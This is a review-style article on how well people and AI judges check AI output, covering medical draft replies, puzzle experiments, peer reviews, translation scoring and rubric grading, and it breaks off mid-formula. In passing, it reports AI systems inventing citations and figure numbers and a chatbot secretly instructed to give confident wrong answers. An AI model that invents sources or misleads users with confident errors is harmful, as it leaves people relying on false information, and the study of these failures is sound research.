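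*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of drafted replies. In one of them, cancer doctors judged that about 7% of the AI-drafted replies to 100 invented patient messages posed a risk of severe harm or death. If dangerous drafts are that rare or rarer in practice, the low-prevalence effect predicts that doctors will miss a larger share of them than in a test with more errors.

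### Following a wrong answer to a puzzle

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) compares people with and without AI, which the physicians' experiment did not do. Its three experiments used reasoning puzzles and, together with a small online replication, collected 9,593 answers from 1,372 participants. In a typical puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5p, but most people first think it costs 10p.

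Participants could consult a chatbot for each puzzle. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short, confident explanation. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had access to the chatbot, which they consulted on just over half of the puzzles. Those who consulted it followed its answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong.

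People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones, counting the puzzles on which they didn't consult it. They were also more confident (77% compared with 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. In Wharton Executive Education (2026), Shaw points out that AI answers sound confident, with few signs of doubt. But the 79.8% overstates how often people gave up their own judgement. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves, so some participants who agreed with it had probably already thought of 10p. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

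In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% among people without the chatbot. Among those who used the chatbot at least twice, it lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the chatbot was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. People did worse in general, partly because the researchers counted late answers as wrong, but the limit did not reliably change how often they followed wrong advice (72.3% with the limit and 74.6% without it).

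In the third experiment, with 450 participants, some earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The table compares them with participants who received neither:

| | No incentives or feedback | Incentives and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the chatbot's wrong answers | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed its right answers | 87.6% | 92.2% |
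| Solved the puzzle, chatbot wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Solved the puzzle, chatbot right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved the puzzle, no chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People who had incentives and feedback rejected more wrong answers and fewer right ones, so they had not just become more suspicious. Their sensitivity (*d′*), calculated with rejected wrong answers as catches and rejected right answers as false alarms, rose from about 0.3 to 1.2. But when the chatbot was wrong, they still solved only 45.5% of the puzzles, compared with 64.2% without it. Shaw and Nave always gave the incentives and feedback together, so the experiment can't show which helped.

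Unlike the participants, who had no duty to check the chatbot and lost at most a small prize if they were wrong, a physician is responsible for a patient, has years of training and can consult the medical record. These differences could make professional review either better or worse than the participants' checking. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that their results may not apply outside the laboratory and that their puzzles test only one form of reasoning.

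But a puzzle contains everything needed to check the answer. Anyone who adds 10p and £1.10 can see that the total is wrong. A doctor reviewing a draft may need current vaccination guidance or a fact that the patient hasn't mentioned. The physicians also missed most of the errors despite their training.

Trust may link the two experiments more directly. In the puzzle experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts. But the puzzle result is a correlation, so it doesn't show that lowering doctors' trust would help them catch more errors.

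### Which instructions improve reasoning

An employer who wants reviewers to think harder can tell them to be careful, slow them down, pay them for accuracy, ask for reasons or train them. Isler and Yilmaz (2022), in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, compared such methods in an online experiment with 3,667 people and 18 conditions, including two controls. Everyone answered five questions that each had a tempting wrong answer, including the bat-and-ball problem.

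The table gives the average number of right answers for the main conditions, worked out from the published scores:

| What participants had to do | Right answers out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Long training: answer three trick questions, read explanations, write down the lessons | 3.2 |
| Short training: answer the same questions and see the right answers | 2.7 |
| Explain each answer in writing | 2.5 |
| Earn 20p for each right answer | 2.5 |
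| Rely on reason rather than emotion | 2.3 |
| Wait at least 20 seconds before answering | 2.3 |
| Wait at least 10 seconds before answering | 2.2 |
| Nothing special (controls) | 2.2 |
| Answer within 10 seconds | 1.6 |
| Answer within 5 seconds | 1.5 |
| Rely on emotion rather than reason | 1.4 |

Training helped most, and written explanations and payment helped slightly. Neither telling people to reason nor making them wait made a significant difference. People could apparently think worse when asked to, but not better. Those who waited had no reason to reconsider if they saw nothing wrong with their first answer.

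The long training combined practice, feedback, explanations and writing, and both kinds of training ended with an instruction to reflect. Participants also saw a prompt beside every question to reconsider their first answer, so the experiment can't show which part produced the benefit. It also doesn't show how long the benefit lasts, because it tested people immediately after the training. People may simply have learned from the trick questions in the training to expect more of them.

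Writing an explanation may help only if people do it before committing to an answer. In another condition, participants first answered within five seconds, then had at least ten seconds to reconsider and explain a final answer. Their final answers were no better than the controls'. Perhaps they defended their first answer, although the experiment did not test this. A review form could have the same weakness if reviewers give their reasons after pressing "approve".

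These results suggest that people who check AI drafts would benefit more from practising on faulty examples, with the errors explained, than from a notice telling them to read carefully. However, the participants only had to think about the question, without an AI answer to check. More thought might have helped some physicians recognise ketoacidosis from the child's symptoms, but it could not have revealed that the vaccination guidance had changed.

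### The cost of editing

Health systems introduce AI drafts to save doctors time, but time spent checking them reduces the saving. Seegmiller and colleagues estimated how much work the drafts leave for the doctor. They collected 146,000 pairs of patient messages and clinician replies from a hospital's patient portal. They trained models on about 144,000 of the pairs and tested the models' drafts for 700 messages, 100 of them partly synthetic.

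For each test message, a specially trained AI model compared the draft with a clinician's own reply. It counted the content that matched (*M*), the content the clinician would have to delete (*D*) and the content the clinician would have to add (*A*). The researchers combined these counts as follows:

precision = *M* / (*M* + *D*)

recall = *M* / (*M* + *A*)

edit-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

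Suppose a clinician would write four sentences, and the AI draft has ten, two of which match hers. The draft's precision is 0.2, its recall is 0.5 and its edit-F1 score is 0.29. The best models in the study scored slightly lower, at 0.25 and 0.26. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret these scores as a 25–26% reduction in editing.

That interpretation is generous, because the clinician in the example has to delete eight sentences and write two, when she could have written four from the start. The score gives deletions and additions equal weight, although deleting a sentence usually takes less time than writing one. Whether the draft saves her time depends mainly on how long she takes to read it and decide what to keep.

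A low score also doesn't mean that a draft is bad. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as a draft for another, it scored only 0.24, so the best AI drafts resembled a clinician's reply about as closely as a colleague's did. Much of the estimated editing comes from differences in style and judgement between clinicians, and a doctor might happily send a colleague's wording.

The measure assumes that doctors will turn the draft into the reply they would have written themselves. The physicians in the Biro experiment often did much less. If doctors accept any draft that seems good enough, they will spend less time than the Dartmouth analysis suggests, but they may also send replies with omissions that a full rewrite would have corrected.

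Doctors may spend longer editing a draft than writing their own reply, according to Dartmouth's announcement, but the researchers have yet to measure the time. Tim Burdick, a family physician and one of the researchers, says that colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that drafts will help substantially only when doctors have to edit less than 30% of the content.

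Studies of drafts in practice have found small or inconsistent time savings. In a trial covered by Hu and colleagues, doctors with access to drafts spent more time reading, took as long to reply as before and sent longer messages. In another study, doctors spent as much time as before but reported less exhaustion and a lighter workload. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes research at New York University in which drafts saved about 20 seconds per response, though reviewing and editing might cancel out that gain.

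Doctors also ignore most drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals in New York City, who used 19.4% of the drafts. The system drafted a reply to every message, though 80% of messages received no reply, so staff had extra text to look at. In another live system covered by Hu and colleagues, only 2.6% of drafts went out with little or no editing. The simulated exercise, in which physicians left up to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, may therefore overstate how often unedited errors reach patients. Doctors who can ignore poor drafts probably use the ones that look right, which can include drafts that are missing a warning.

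## Scientists judging AI answers and AI peer reviews

Scientists are unusually well placed to judge an AI system's answers about papers they wrote, because they know the material and have the source at hand. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) compiled a list of errors that such systems make, then observed ten scientists judging answers first without the list and then with it.

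### Building the error list

Two scientists on the research team wrote 68 questions about nine of their own papers, and an AI system searched the papers and answered them. The two scientists and an AI developer then described each answer's qualities and faults in their own words. Of the 49 different descriptions they used, 20 came from both the scientists and the developer, 15 from the scientists alone, and 14 from the developer alone. A list written by either side would therefore have left out much of what the other noticed.

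The team grouped the faults into 20 error patterns in seven categories: incorrect answers, invented content, incomplete answers, misread questions, failures to combine sources, poor formatting, and technical failures.

### What ten scientists noticed

For the second stage, ten other scientists at NASA's Langley Research Center each chose three of their own papers and wrote twelve questions. In a two-hour session, they first read the answers and commented aloud on any shortcomings. They then worked through 34 questions based on the error list. The table shows how many scientists reported some of the errors at each stage:

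| Error in the AI's answers | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Misunderstood the question | 8 | 1 |
| Left out important references | 2 | 3 |
| Answered a different question | 1 | 2 |
| Invented page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Invented all or part of a citation | 1 | 8 |

The second column apparently counts only what the list added, since all ten scientists had already noticed misinterpretations without it. The list added little on errors of substance but much on citations. The figure of eight is slightly uncertain, because the paper's text names only five scientists who found invented citations with the list.

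In the first stage, the scientists combined intuition with some checking. All of them compared answers with their papers, and many checked numbers, tables and equations. But only one deliberately checked the references. Another found a faulty one by chance, because the AI had got that scientist's own name wrong. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the scientists did not know how often AI systems invent citations and had little time to look them up. An invented citation also looks much like a real one, so a reader has no reason to question it, just as the experienced reader of financial briefs had no reason to question the $412 million figure.

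The scientists' knowledge of their fields helped them most with answers that sounded right. When one asked what a diffractive optic is, the system explained that it changes light through reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. The scientist saw at once that the answer left out diffraction, the principle the device is named after. Another answer described the properties and uses of these optics when the question was how they are made. Most of its statements were true, so checking them one by one would have revealed little.

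When scientists read without the list, they also noticed invented equations, invented technical properties and false claims about outside knowledge. The list had no separate items for these errors because the first 68 answers had not led Martin-Boyle and colleagues to define them. The team added all three afterwards. Free reading can therefore find kinds of error that a checklist's writers have not yet thought of.

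### How far the result goes

The study included only ten scientists, all from one research centre, so it can show that experts sometimes overlook citations but not how often. Nobody independently counted the errors in the answers, so the study can't show what share of them the scientists missed or how many sound statements they wrongly criticised.

The scientists also always read the answers first without the list, then with it. Some might have found the citations on a second reading without the list, but rereading alone would probably not have added so much on citations and so little elsewhere. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed another group that reread the answers without the list.

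The AI system used Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model that the researchers could run on their own computers. Newer models may make different errors. Reviewers rarely know the source as well as its author does, so they may miss more of the substantive errors than these scientists did.

The scientists found the 34 questions tiring. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that software could check citations against digital libraries, leaving experts to judge whether an answer misses the point. This would remove the dullest items from the experts' checklist, including the one that added most in the study.

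The scientists disagreed about what made an answer good, even with their own papers in front of them. Some wanted full technical detail, while others called the same amount wordy. Some liked the system to admit that it didn't know, and others found this frustrating.

### Forty-five scientists and 2,960 criticisms

A larger study measured how often experts agree. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, collected peer reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They also had three AI models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, review the same manuscripts. The researchers divided the reviews into 2,960 criticisms, and 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging them.

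For each criticism, the scientist answered up to three questions in order:

- Is its main point correct and clearly stated?
- If so, is it significant, marginally significant or not significant?
- If it is at least marginally significant, does it come with enough evidence?

This procedure is analytic in form, but unlike a rubric that produces marks, it has no rule for adding up the answers.

A reviewer can check some AI criticisms against the paper's text, but judging others requires knowing what the field expects. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a paper on air pollution in China had not corrected a known bias in climate models. The scientist judging this criticism pointed to lines 489–496, where the paper described the correction, so anyone who found those lines could see that the AI was wrong. GPT-5.2 complained that a particle physics paper lacked the details needed to reproduce its analysis.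 The scientist judging that complaint agreed that the details were missing but called it irrelevant, because physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, normally keep such details internal.

On average across papers, scientists judged 92.3% of criticisms by each paper's best human reviewer to be correct, compared with 81.9% to 86.2% for the three AI models. But the scientists rated the AI models' correct criticisms as more significant. GPT-5.2 had the highest share of criticisms judged correct, fully significant and well supported (60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer).

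The instructions may explain part of the AI's advantage on significance. The researchers told the models to raise at most five points, all of them significant, whereas the human reviewers averaged 8.8 points and could point out typing errors. Leaving out minor points raises the share of significant ones, although Kim and colleagues call the limit a stricter bar for the AI. The scientists could also see which reviews came from AI, which may have raised or lowered their ratings.

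### Why high agreement can mean little

Two scientists independently judged the criticisms of 27 papers. The table shows how often they agreed. The last column is calculated from the other figures:

| Question | Criticisms | Agreement | Kappa | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 80% |
| Significance | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 42% |
| Sufficiency of evidence | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 86% |

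Cohen's kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each person gave each answer as often as they actually did, but at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Rearranging the formula gives the chance agreement for correctness:

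*p*ₑ = (*p*ₒ − *κ*) / (1 − *κ*) = (0.858 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28) ≈ 0.80

Chance agreement is so high because the scientists called most criticisms correct. Two people who each said "correct" at random 89% of the time would both say it for 79% of the criticisms and both say "not correct" for another 1%, so they would agree 80% of the time without reading anything. The scientists agreed about six percentage points more often than that, out of a possible 20.

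Judging from the published numbers, the scientists agreed well on which criticisms were sound but poorly on which were faulty. They rated significance only for criticisms they had judged correct, so the 743 criticisms in the second row are presumably those that both accepted. They agreed on 85.8% of the 908 criticisms, or 779, so they both rejected 36 and split on the other 129. Of the 165 criticisms that at least one scientist rejected, both rejected only 22%.

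The scientists agreed more often about faulty AI criticisms than about faulty human ones. By the same calculation, at least one scientist rejected 67 AI criticisms, and both rejected 25 of these (37%). For human criticisms, both rejected 11 of 98 (11%). Each AI criticism came with quotations and an explanation, which may have made its errors easier to confirm. The AI may also have made more obvious errors, such as saying that something was missing when it was in the paper.

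Kim and colleagues prefer another measure, Gwet's AC1, which gives 0.82 for correctness. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two possible answers and *q* as the average share of "correct" judgements, the estimate is 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is about 20% here instead of kappa's 80%. Kappa can be low simply because one answer is much more common, and AC1 avoids this. But an AC1 of 0.82 obscures how seldom the scientists rejected the same criticisms, which matters most in a search for faults.

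The same problem affects tests of AI judges. Kim and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.9% on correctness when judging these 908 criticisms, close to the level of agreement between scientists. But a program that called every criticism correct would have agreed with the average scientist about 89% of the time, so the 87.9% alone doesn't show that the model can recognise a faulty criticism.

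### Is correctness easier to judge than significance?

Scientists agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time, compared with 59.9% for significance. These figures don't establish that correctness is easier to judge.

The correctness question had two possible answers and the significance question had three. If one scientist chose "significant" and the other "marginally significant", they counted as disagreeing, although their views may have been close. Chance agreement was 80% for correctness but 42% for significance, because the significance question had more options and a more even spread of answers. Corrected for chance, agreement was slightly higher for significance (kappa 0.31) than for correctness (0.28). This doesn't mean significance was the easier question, because kappa also depends on the number of options and how often people use each one.

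The scientists also answered the two questions about different sets of criticisms. The comparison of significance ratings excluded criticisms whose correctness they had disagreed about.

Some disagreements about correctness may have been differences in strictness. The instructions told scientists to choose "not correct" if they had any slight doubt, or if the main point was unclear. Two scientists could understand a criticism equally well and still differ on how much doubt was enough. In signal detection theory, this would be a difference in criterion. The scientists had no training session where they could agree on a common standard.

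Two scientists can also agree and both be wrong, for example when they accept a false criticism because they overlooked the same paragraph. A fair test of whether correctness or significance is easier to judge would need criticisms whose correctness and significance were already known, and the same number of answer options for both questions. But it is hard to see what could serve as the right answer for significance.

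### Reviews that look analytic

A peer review can have numbered points, quotations and references without containing much analysis. In *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to tell the difference automatically by having an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, label 3,563 reviews as mainly intuitive, mainly analytic, mixed or not an evaluation. Reviews counted as intuitive if they relied on general impressions and unsupported verdicts such as "novel", and as analytic if they linked specific evidence to conclusions the paper's authors could dispute.

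The sample included 1,155 human reviews from three machine-learning conferences in 2025 and 101 AI reviews from a public showcase of Stanford's AI reviewer. The model classified 74% of the AI reviews as analytic, compared with 21% of the human ones.

The model also checked the reviews for eight signs of biased reasoning. The most common in human reviews was "checklist inflation", a long list of points without real analysis behind them. It appeared in 45% of the AI reviews and a larger share of the human ones. Since 74% of the AI reviews were labelled analytic, at least 19% must have been labelled both analytic and inflated.

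The judging model received only the reviews and some details about them, such as the conference, not the papers. It could recognise specific claims and quotations but could not check them. For example, the false criticism of the air pollution paper named a specific bias, quoted the manuscript and referred to other research. It would probably have looked analytic to a judge that could not check it against lines 489–496. Chen and colleagues accept this limit and say that their labels describe the text, not how the reviewer thought.

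Length explains much of the difference between AI and human reviews. On a five-point scale of reasoning quality, the AI reviews scored 0.65 points higher before adjustment. Chen and colleagues then adjusted for length and venue, which cut the gap by 74%, to 0.17. Even the remaining gap is doubtful, because all the AI reviews came from one source, which the analysis treated as its own venue. The calculation as described therefore cannot separate the effect of AI authorship from the effect of venue. The AI and human reviews also covered different papers, and Stanford may have chosen its better examples for the showcase.

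The labels also depended on which model assigned them. When Claude Sonnet 3.7 classified the same reviews twice, it gave the same label 84% of the time (kappa 0.77). But its labels matched those of Sonnet 4.6, the model behind the main results, on only 33% of reviews (kappa 0.14). The finding that checklist inflation is common therefore depends on one model's labels, and no human experts confirmed it.

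A small experiment suggested that an AI judge can separate substance from form to some extent. For each of 35 papers, Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote two reviews of about 250 words with similar amounts of specific detail. One focused on a central concern that the authors could test, and the other raised only side issues. The review with the central concern scored higher for 33 papers. But models from the same family wrote and rated the reviews, and the central concerns were not known errors in the papers.

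## Scoring AI translations and answers

Researchers who evaluate machine translation have often collected both itemised marks and overall scores for the same outputs. Much of this work uses data from WMT, an annual conference on machine translation at which human raters judge competing systems. The raters score one segment at a time, usually a sentence or a paragraph.

### Three ways to score a translation

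The itemised method is called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) set out a widely used version in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. The rater highlights each error, up to five in a segment, and chooses a category and a severity for it. The main categories are accuracy, fluency, terminology, style and local conventions such as date formats. A major error could mislead the reader, while a minor one is noticeable but doesn't change the meaning. A neutral mark records a personal preference. A fixed rule then converts the marks into penalty points:

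| Mark | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Neutral mark | 0 |
| Segment too garbled for individual marks | 25 |

The weights are partly a practical choice. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and kept 5 because it best combined a stable ranking of systems with clear differences between them.

In direct assessment, the rater scores the whole segment from 0 to 100 without marking individual errors. WMT adopted this method in 2017 and later added descriptions of the quality levels to the scale.

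*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) introduced ESA, a method that combines checklists and intuition. The rater marks each error as major or minor, without classifying its type, and then scores the segment from 0 to 100 with the marks still visible.

One of their examples is the English sentence "All collards, kale, chard is transplanted." The German translation says, roughly, that all cabbages, kale and lard are transplanted. The three methods could treat it as follows:

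| Method | What the rater records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct assessment | A single number | 40 out of 100 |
| MQM | "Lard" as a major mistranslation, "cabbages" as a minor one | 5 + 1 = 6 penalty points |
| ESA | The same two words, then a number | 17 out of 100 |

Only the 17 comes from a real rater, and the other two results are illustrations. Unlike the direct assessment score, the MQM penalty shows what the rater disliked, but it depends on how severe the rater thinks each error is. A gardener might call "cabbages" a major error too, which would raise the penalty to 10.

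Another of their examples shows a weakness of fixed weights. An AI system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" with a German verb for entering data. That verb has two parts at opposite ends of the sentence, so the rater had to mark one mistake twice. If all the marks had the same severity, the MQM rule would penalize this sentence as much as the one about lard, although the ESA raters gave this sentence 70 and the lard sentence 17.

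### How the ranking of systems changed

Freitag and colleagues compared rating methods and groups of raters on translations from WMT's 2020 competition. For English to German, they used translations from seven machine systems and three human translations, one of them a deliberately free paraphrase. WMT already had scores for these from a mix of researchers and translators. They added overall scores from 0 to 6 by crowd workers and six professional translators, and had six other professionals mark errors with MQM.

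The table shows where each method ranked the ten sets of translations:

| Translation | WMT raters, overall score | Crowd, overall score | Professionals, overall score | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human paraphrase | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Tohoku | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| OPPO | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| eTranslation | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Tencent | 6 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
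| Huoshan | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Online-B | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Online-A | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The professionals' overall scores produced the same ranking as MQM except for one reversed pair of neighbours. The rank correlation with MQM, calculated from the table, is 0.99 for the professionals, 0.90 for the crowd and 0.43 for the WMT raters. For Chinese to English, the professionals' two rankings also matched except for one tie, but the crowd's correlation with MQM was only 0.32. The crowd ranked one of the two human translations seventh out of ten, while the professionals ranked both at the top with either method.

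So the choice of raters affected the ranking much more than the choice between itemised marks and an overall score. The professionals also had an advantage in numbers, because three of them scored each segment, compared with one crowd worker. But other evidence suggests that the two groups judge differently. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) describes an earlier project covering 11 languages, in which crowd workers gave machine translations higher marks than professional translators did and corrected very little. The low rank of the paraphrase also fits this. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to compare with the original.

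The two methods agreed much less about individual segments, where the correlation between the professionals' overall scores and their MQM scores was only about 0.5. These differences largely cancel out when researchers average more than a thousand segments to rank a system. But a reviewer deciding whether one translation is good enough has no average to rely on, so the choice of method could matter a great deal.

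These correlations don't show which method is better for a single translation. Freitag and colleagues measured the other methods against MQM, so Hammond's objection to treating a formula as the right answer could apply to their comparison.

Freitag and colleagues also argue that MQM separates close systems better. Their example is two Chinese–English systems that differed by 0.04 in overall scores and 0.19 in MQM, though their published averages put the MQM difference at 0.29. But the two scales are very different. As a share of the distance between the best and worst of the ten translations, the gap was 9% with overall scores and 12% with MQM, so MQM's advantage was small.

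MQM is more useful than an overall score for finding out what is wrong with a system's translations. Raters' marks showed that Tohoku's system was unusually accurate but only average in fluency, while eTranslation's was very fluent but less accurate. However, the penalties for major errors alone gave nearly the same ranking as the penalties for all errors, so the time raters spent on small faults changed the ranking very little. Raters also marked errors differently. On English–German, one of the six hardly ever used the category for awkward style, and the strictest gave 45% more penalty points than the most lenient.

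### Marking errors and then giving a score

Kocmi and colleagues compared ESA with MQM on English–German translations by 12 machine systems and one human translator, taken from WMT's 2023 competition. A group of 8 bilingual speakers and a group of 10 translators used ESA, while 10 professionals with MQM experience used MQM. The researchers compared all the results with MQM marks that another team had collected earlier.

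ESA ranked the systems as well as MQM did. Each method put 74 of the 78 possible pairs among the thirteen sets of translations in the same order as the earlier team. Direct assessment scores from the original competition did clearly worse. One likely reason is that direct assessment tends to reward fluency, even when the translation is inaccurate.

For individual segments, the researchers calculated two results from each ESA rater's work. One was the score that the rater gave, and the other was the penalty that fixed weights would produce from the same marks:

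| | Correlation with the earlier MQM scores |
|---|---|
| ESA, first group: rater's score | 0.227 |
| ESA, first group: fixed weights | 0.170 |
| ESA, second group: rater's score | 0.250 |
| ESA, second group: fixed weights | 0.236 |
| MQM, new raters | 0.189 |
| Direct assessment | 0.209 |

The raters' own scores agreed better with the standard than the fixed rule's scores did, even though the standard itself came from fixed weights. Raters may have allowed for things the rule doesn't account for, such as a single mistake marked twice. They may also have done better because they could distinguish between segments with no marks. The first group made an average of 0.45 marks per segment, so more than half of the segments had none. The rule gives all of these the same score, whereas a rater can give one 85 and another 100. All the correlations are low, so none of the methods predicted the earlier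 team's view of a particular segment well.

The comparison of agreement between raters is less fair. The two ESA groups' scores had a correlation of 0.48, compared with 0.28 for the new and earlier MQM teams. Unlike the ESA groups, the two MQM teams used different software. The earlier team also marked over six times as many errors as the new one.

Comparing raters with themselves is fairer. Two months later, Kocmi and colleagues had the same people repeat the work. ESA raters were more consistent on most measures, with a correlation of 0.40 between their old and new scores, compared with 0.19 for MQM. Kocmi and colleagues write that ESA did better on all the measures, but its rank correlation was lower, at 0.149 compared with 0.207 for MQM. Another person can retrace an MQM score from its marks, but the marks are hard to reproduce. The MQM raters marked at least part of the same error again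 only 29% of the time, and with the same severity and detailed category only 8% of the time.

Kocmi and colleagues also planted errors by replacing part of a translation with random words of the same length, so that one sentence ended "the meeting squirrels tense". MQM raters marked 76% of these errors and ESA raters only 56%. Yet ESA raters scored the damaged version lower than the original in 86% of cases, compared with 78% for MQM. In at least 30% of cases, ESA raters gave a lower score without marking the planted error. They may have noticed the damage and not bothered to mark it, although some of the lower scores could be due to chance. MQM raters did better at locating errors, which matters when an audit has to identify each one, but they also had more training.

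ESA was quicker and cheaper than MQM. The typical rater took 34 seconds per segment with ESA and 49 with MQM, and the MQM experts earned twice as much per hour, which made an MQM segment nearly three times as expensive. The researchers had no times for direct assessment, so the study doesn't show how much of the cost comes from marking errors.

### Several translations on one screen

In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) kept ESA but tested two changes to what the rater sees. The raters were professional translators working on English–Japanese material from WMT's 2025 competition.

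The first was a new scale that goes up in steps of five and defines each range of scores. For example, 45 to 60 means that the main ideas come across but the text needs substantial revision. The average difference between two raters' scores for the same translation fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points. Raters marked more errors per segment (3.5, up from 2.8) but took longer (167 seconds, up from 151). New guidelines and a tutorial came with the scale, so the improvement may not be due to the scale alone.

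The second change was to show raters several translations of the same text together. A different group of raters did this part of the study:

| Translations on screen | Seconds per segment | Seconds per marked error | Errors marked per segment | Average difference between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 40.5 | 1.9 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 42.2 | 1.3 | 19.0 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 35.3 | 1.5 | 17.0 |
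| 4 | 59.3 | 38.2 | 1.6 | 19.0 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing raters three translations at once, which cut the time per segment by 31% and made raters agree more. Raters marked fewer errors this way, although the researchers had expected them to find more, since a mistake in one translation can draw attention to the same mistake in another. The time per marked error fell by only 13%, so some of the time saved came from marking fewer errors.

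Raters also gave higher average scores to all ten sets of translations when they saw three together. Perhaps they became more lenient, or comparison stopped them from marking acceptable wording as wrong. Among the better translations, the human one gained the most and moved from fifth place to third. These translations have no answer key, so better agreement doesn't show which set of scores was more accurate. Raters also did not become more consistent with themselves.

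WMT (2026) chose contrastive ESA for this year's human annotations. According to *In the Blind* (2026), the data cover 48 systems and contain 561,481 marked but uncategorized errors in 102,060 annotated items. Leaving out the categories saves a lot of work at this scale, but it gives developers less detail than MQM would have.

Other researchers have combined marks and scores differently. *Pterodactyl* (2026) counts a translation as free of errors only if its ESA score is at least 85 and the rater has marked nothing, so either the overall impression or a single mark can rule it out. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes RATE, a method with five levels of error severity and separate scores for accuracy and fluency, but with an overall score calculated from the marks. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) tested RATE on English-to-Russian translations by a human and the seven best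 machine systems, in which the remaining errors are often small.

### Grading mathematics with a rubric

The evidence on AI answers to questions is more limited. Nobody appears to have asked the same people to judge the same AI answers both with a rubric and by overall preference. But a study of AI-graded mathematics shows how a rubric can mislead a grader.

In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to transcribe handwritten calculus quizzes from the University of California, Irvine, and grade them with a rubric. More than twenty university and high school students then reviewed 3,851 of the graded responses. They judged 79.8% of the AI's evaluations fully correct, 9.6% acceptable and 10.7% (about 410) incorrect.

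Some of the faults came from misread handwriting. The reviewers also found two recurring problems with how the AI applied the rubric. It took marks off valid solutions because the rubric didn't list the student's method, and it gave credit for wrong reasoning that followed the expected steps. In both cases, the AI judged the solution by its form instead of its correctness. Yu and colleagues do not say how often each problem occurred.

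In one example, students had to find the sum of an infinite series, which is 4/243. One student wrote the answer as 4/729 divided by 1/3. That is the same number in an unfinished form, and the working around it was untidy. The AI graded the solution with two rubrics:

| Part of the solution | Fixed rubric |
|---|---|
| Type of series and ratio | 1.0 out of 1 |
| First term | 0.5 out of 1, because the notation was confusing |
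| Sum | 0.5 out of 1, because the student hadn't simplified it |
| Total | 2.0 out of 3 |

The other rubric was more flexible. It required coherent reasoning and the right answer by any valid method. Using it, the AI gave all three points, as the teaching assistant had.

Yu and colleagues responded by grading every solution with both rubrics and keeping the higher mark. On the harder quizzes, the resulting marks were closer to the teaching assistants' than those from either rubric alone. Taking the higher mark can undo unfair deductions, but it also makes the AI more likely to give credit for wrong reasoning, because a bad solution has two chances to earn it. The AI's marks were on average 0.40 points below the teaching assistants', so almost any rule that raised marks would have brought them closer.

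A more detailed rubric can also produce a very different mark. On another problem, a teaching assistant using a few broad categories gave an incomplete solution 2 points, while the AI added up partial credit on four criteria and gave it 5. Yu and colleagues consider both marks defensible.

Two human reviewers using the same rubric independently graded 171 responses and gave exactly the same mark to only about 45% of them. The AI's marks may have influenced the reviewers who checked its evaluations, making them less likely to disagree with it. These reviewers had to think about the mathematics itself to recognise a valid method that the rubric didn't list.

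### When every item must pass

Some rubrics give no partial credit, so an output passes only if it passes every item. Small mistakes on each item add up under this rule, though its strictness seems sensible.

Suppose that a list has *n* checks, that each one wrongly fails a share *e* of sound outputs, and that these mistakes are independent. Then:

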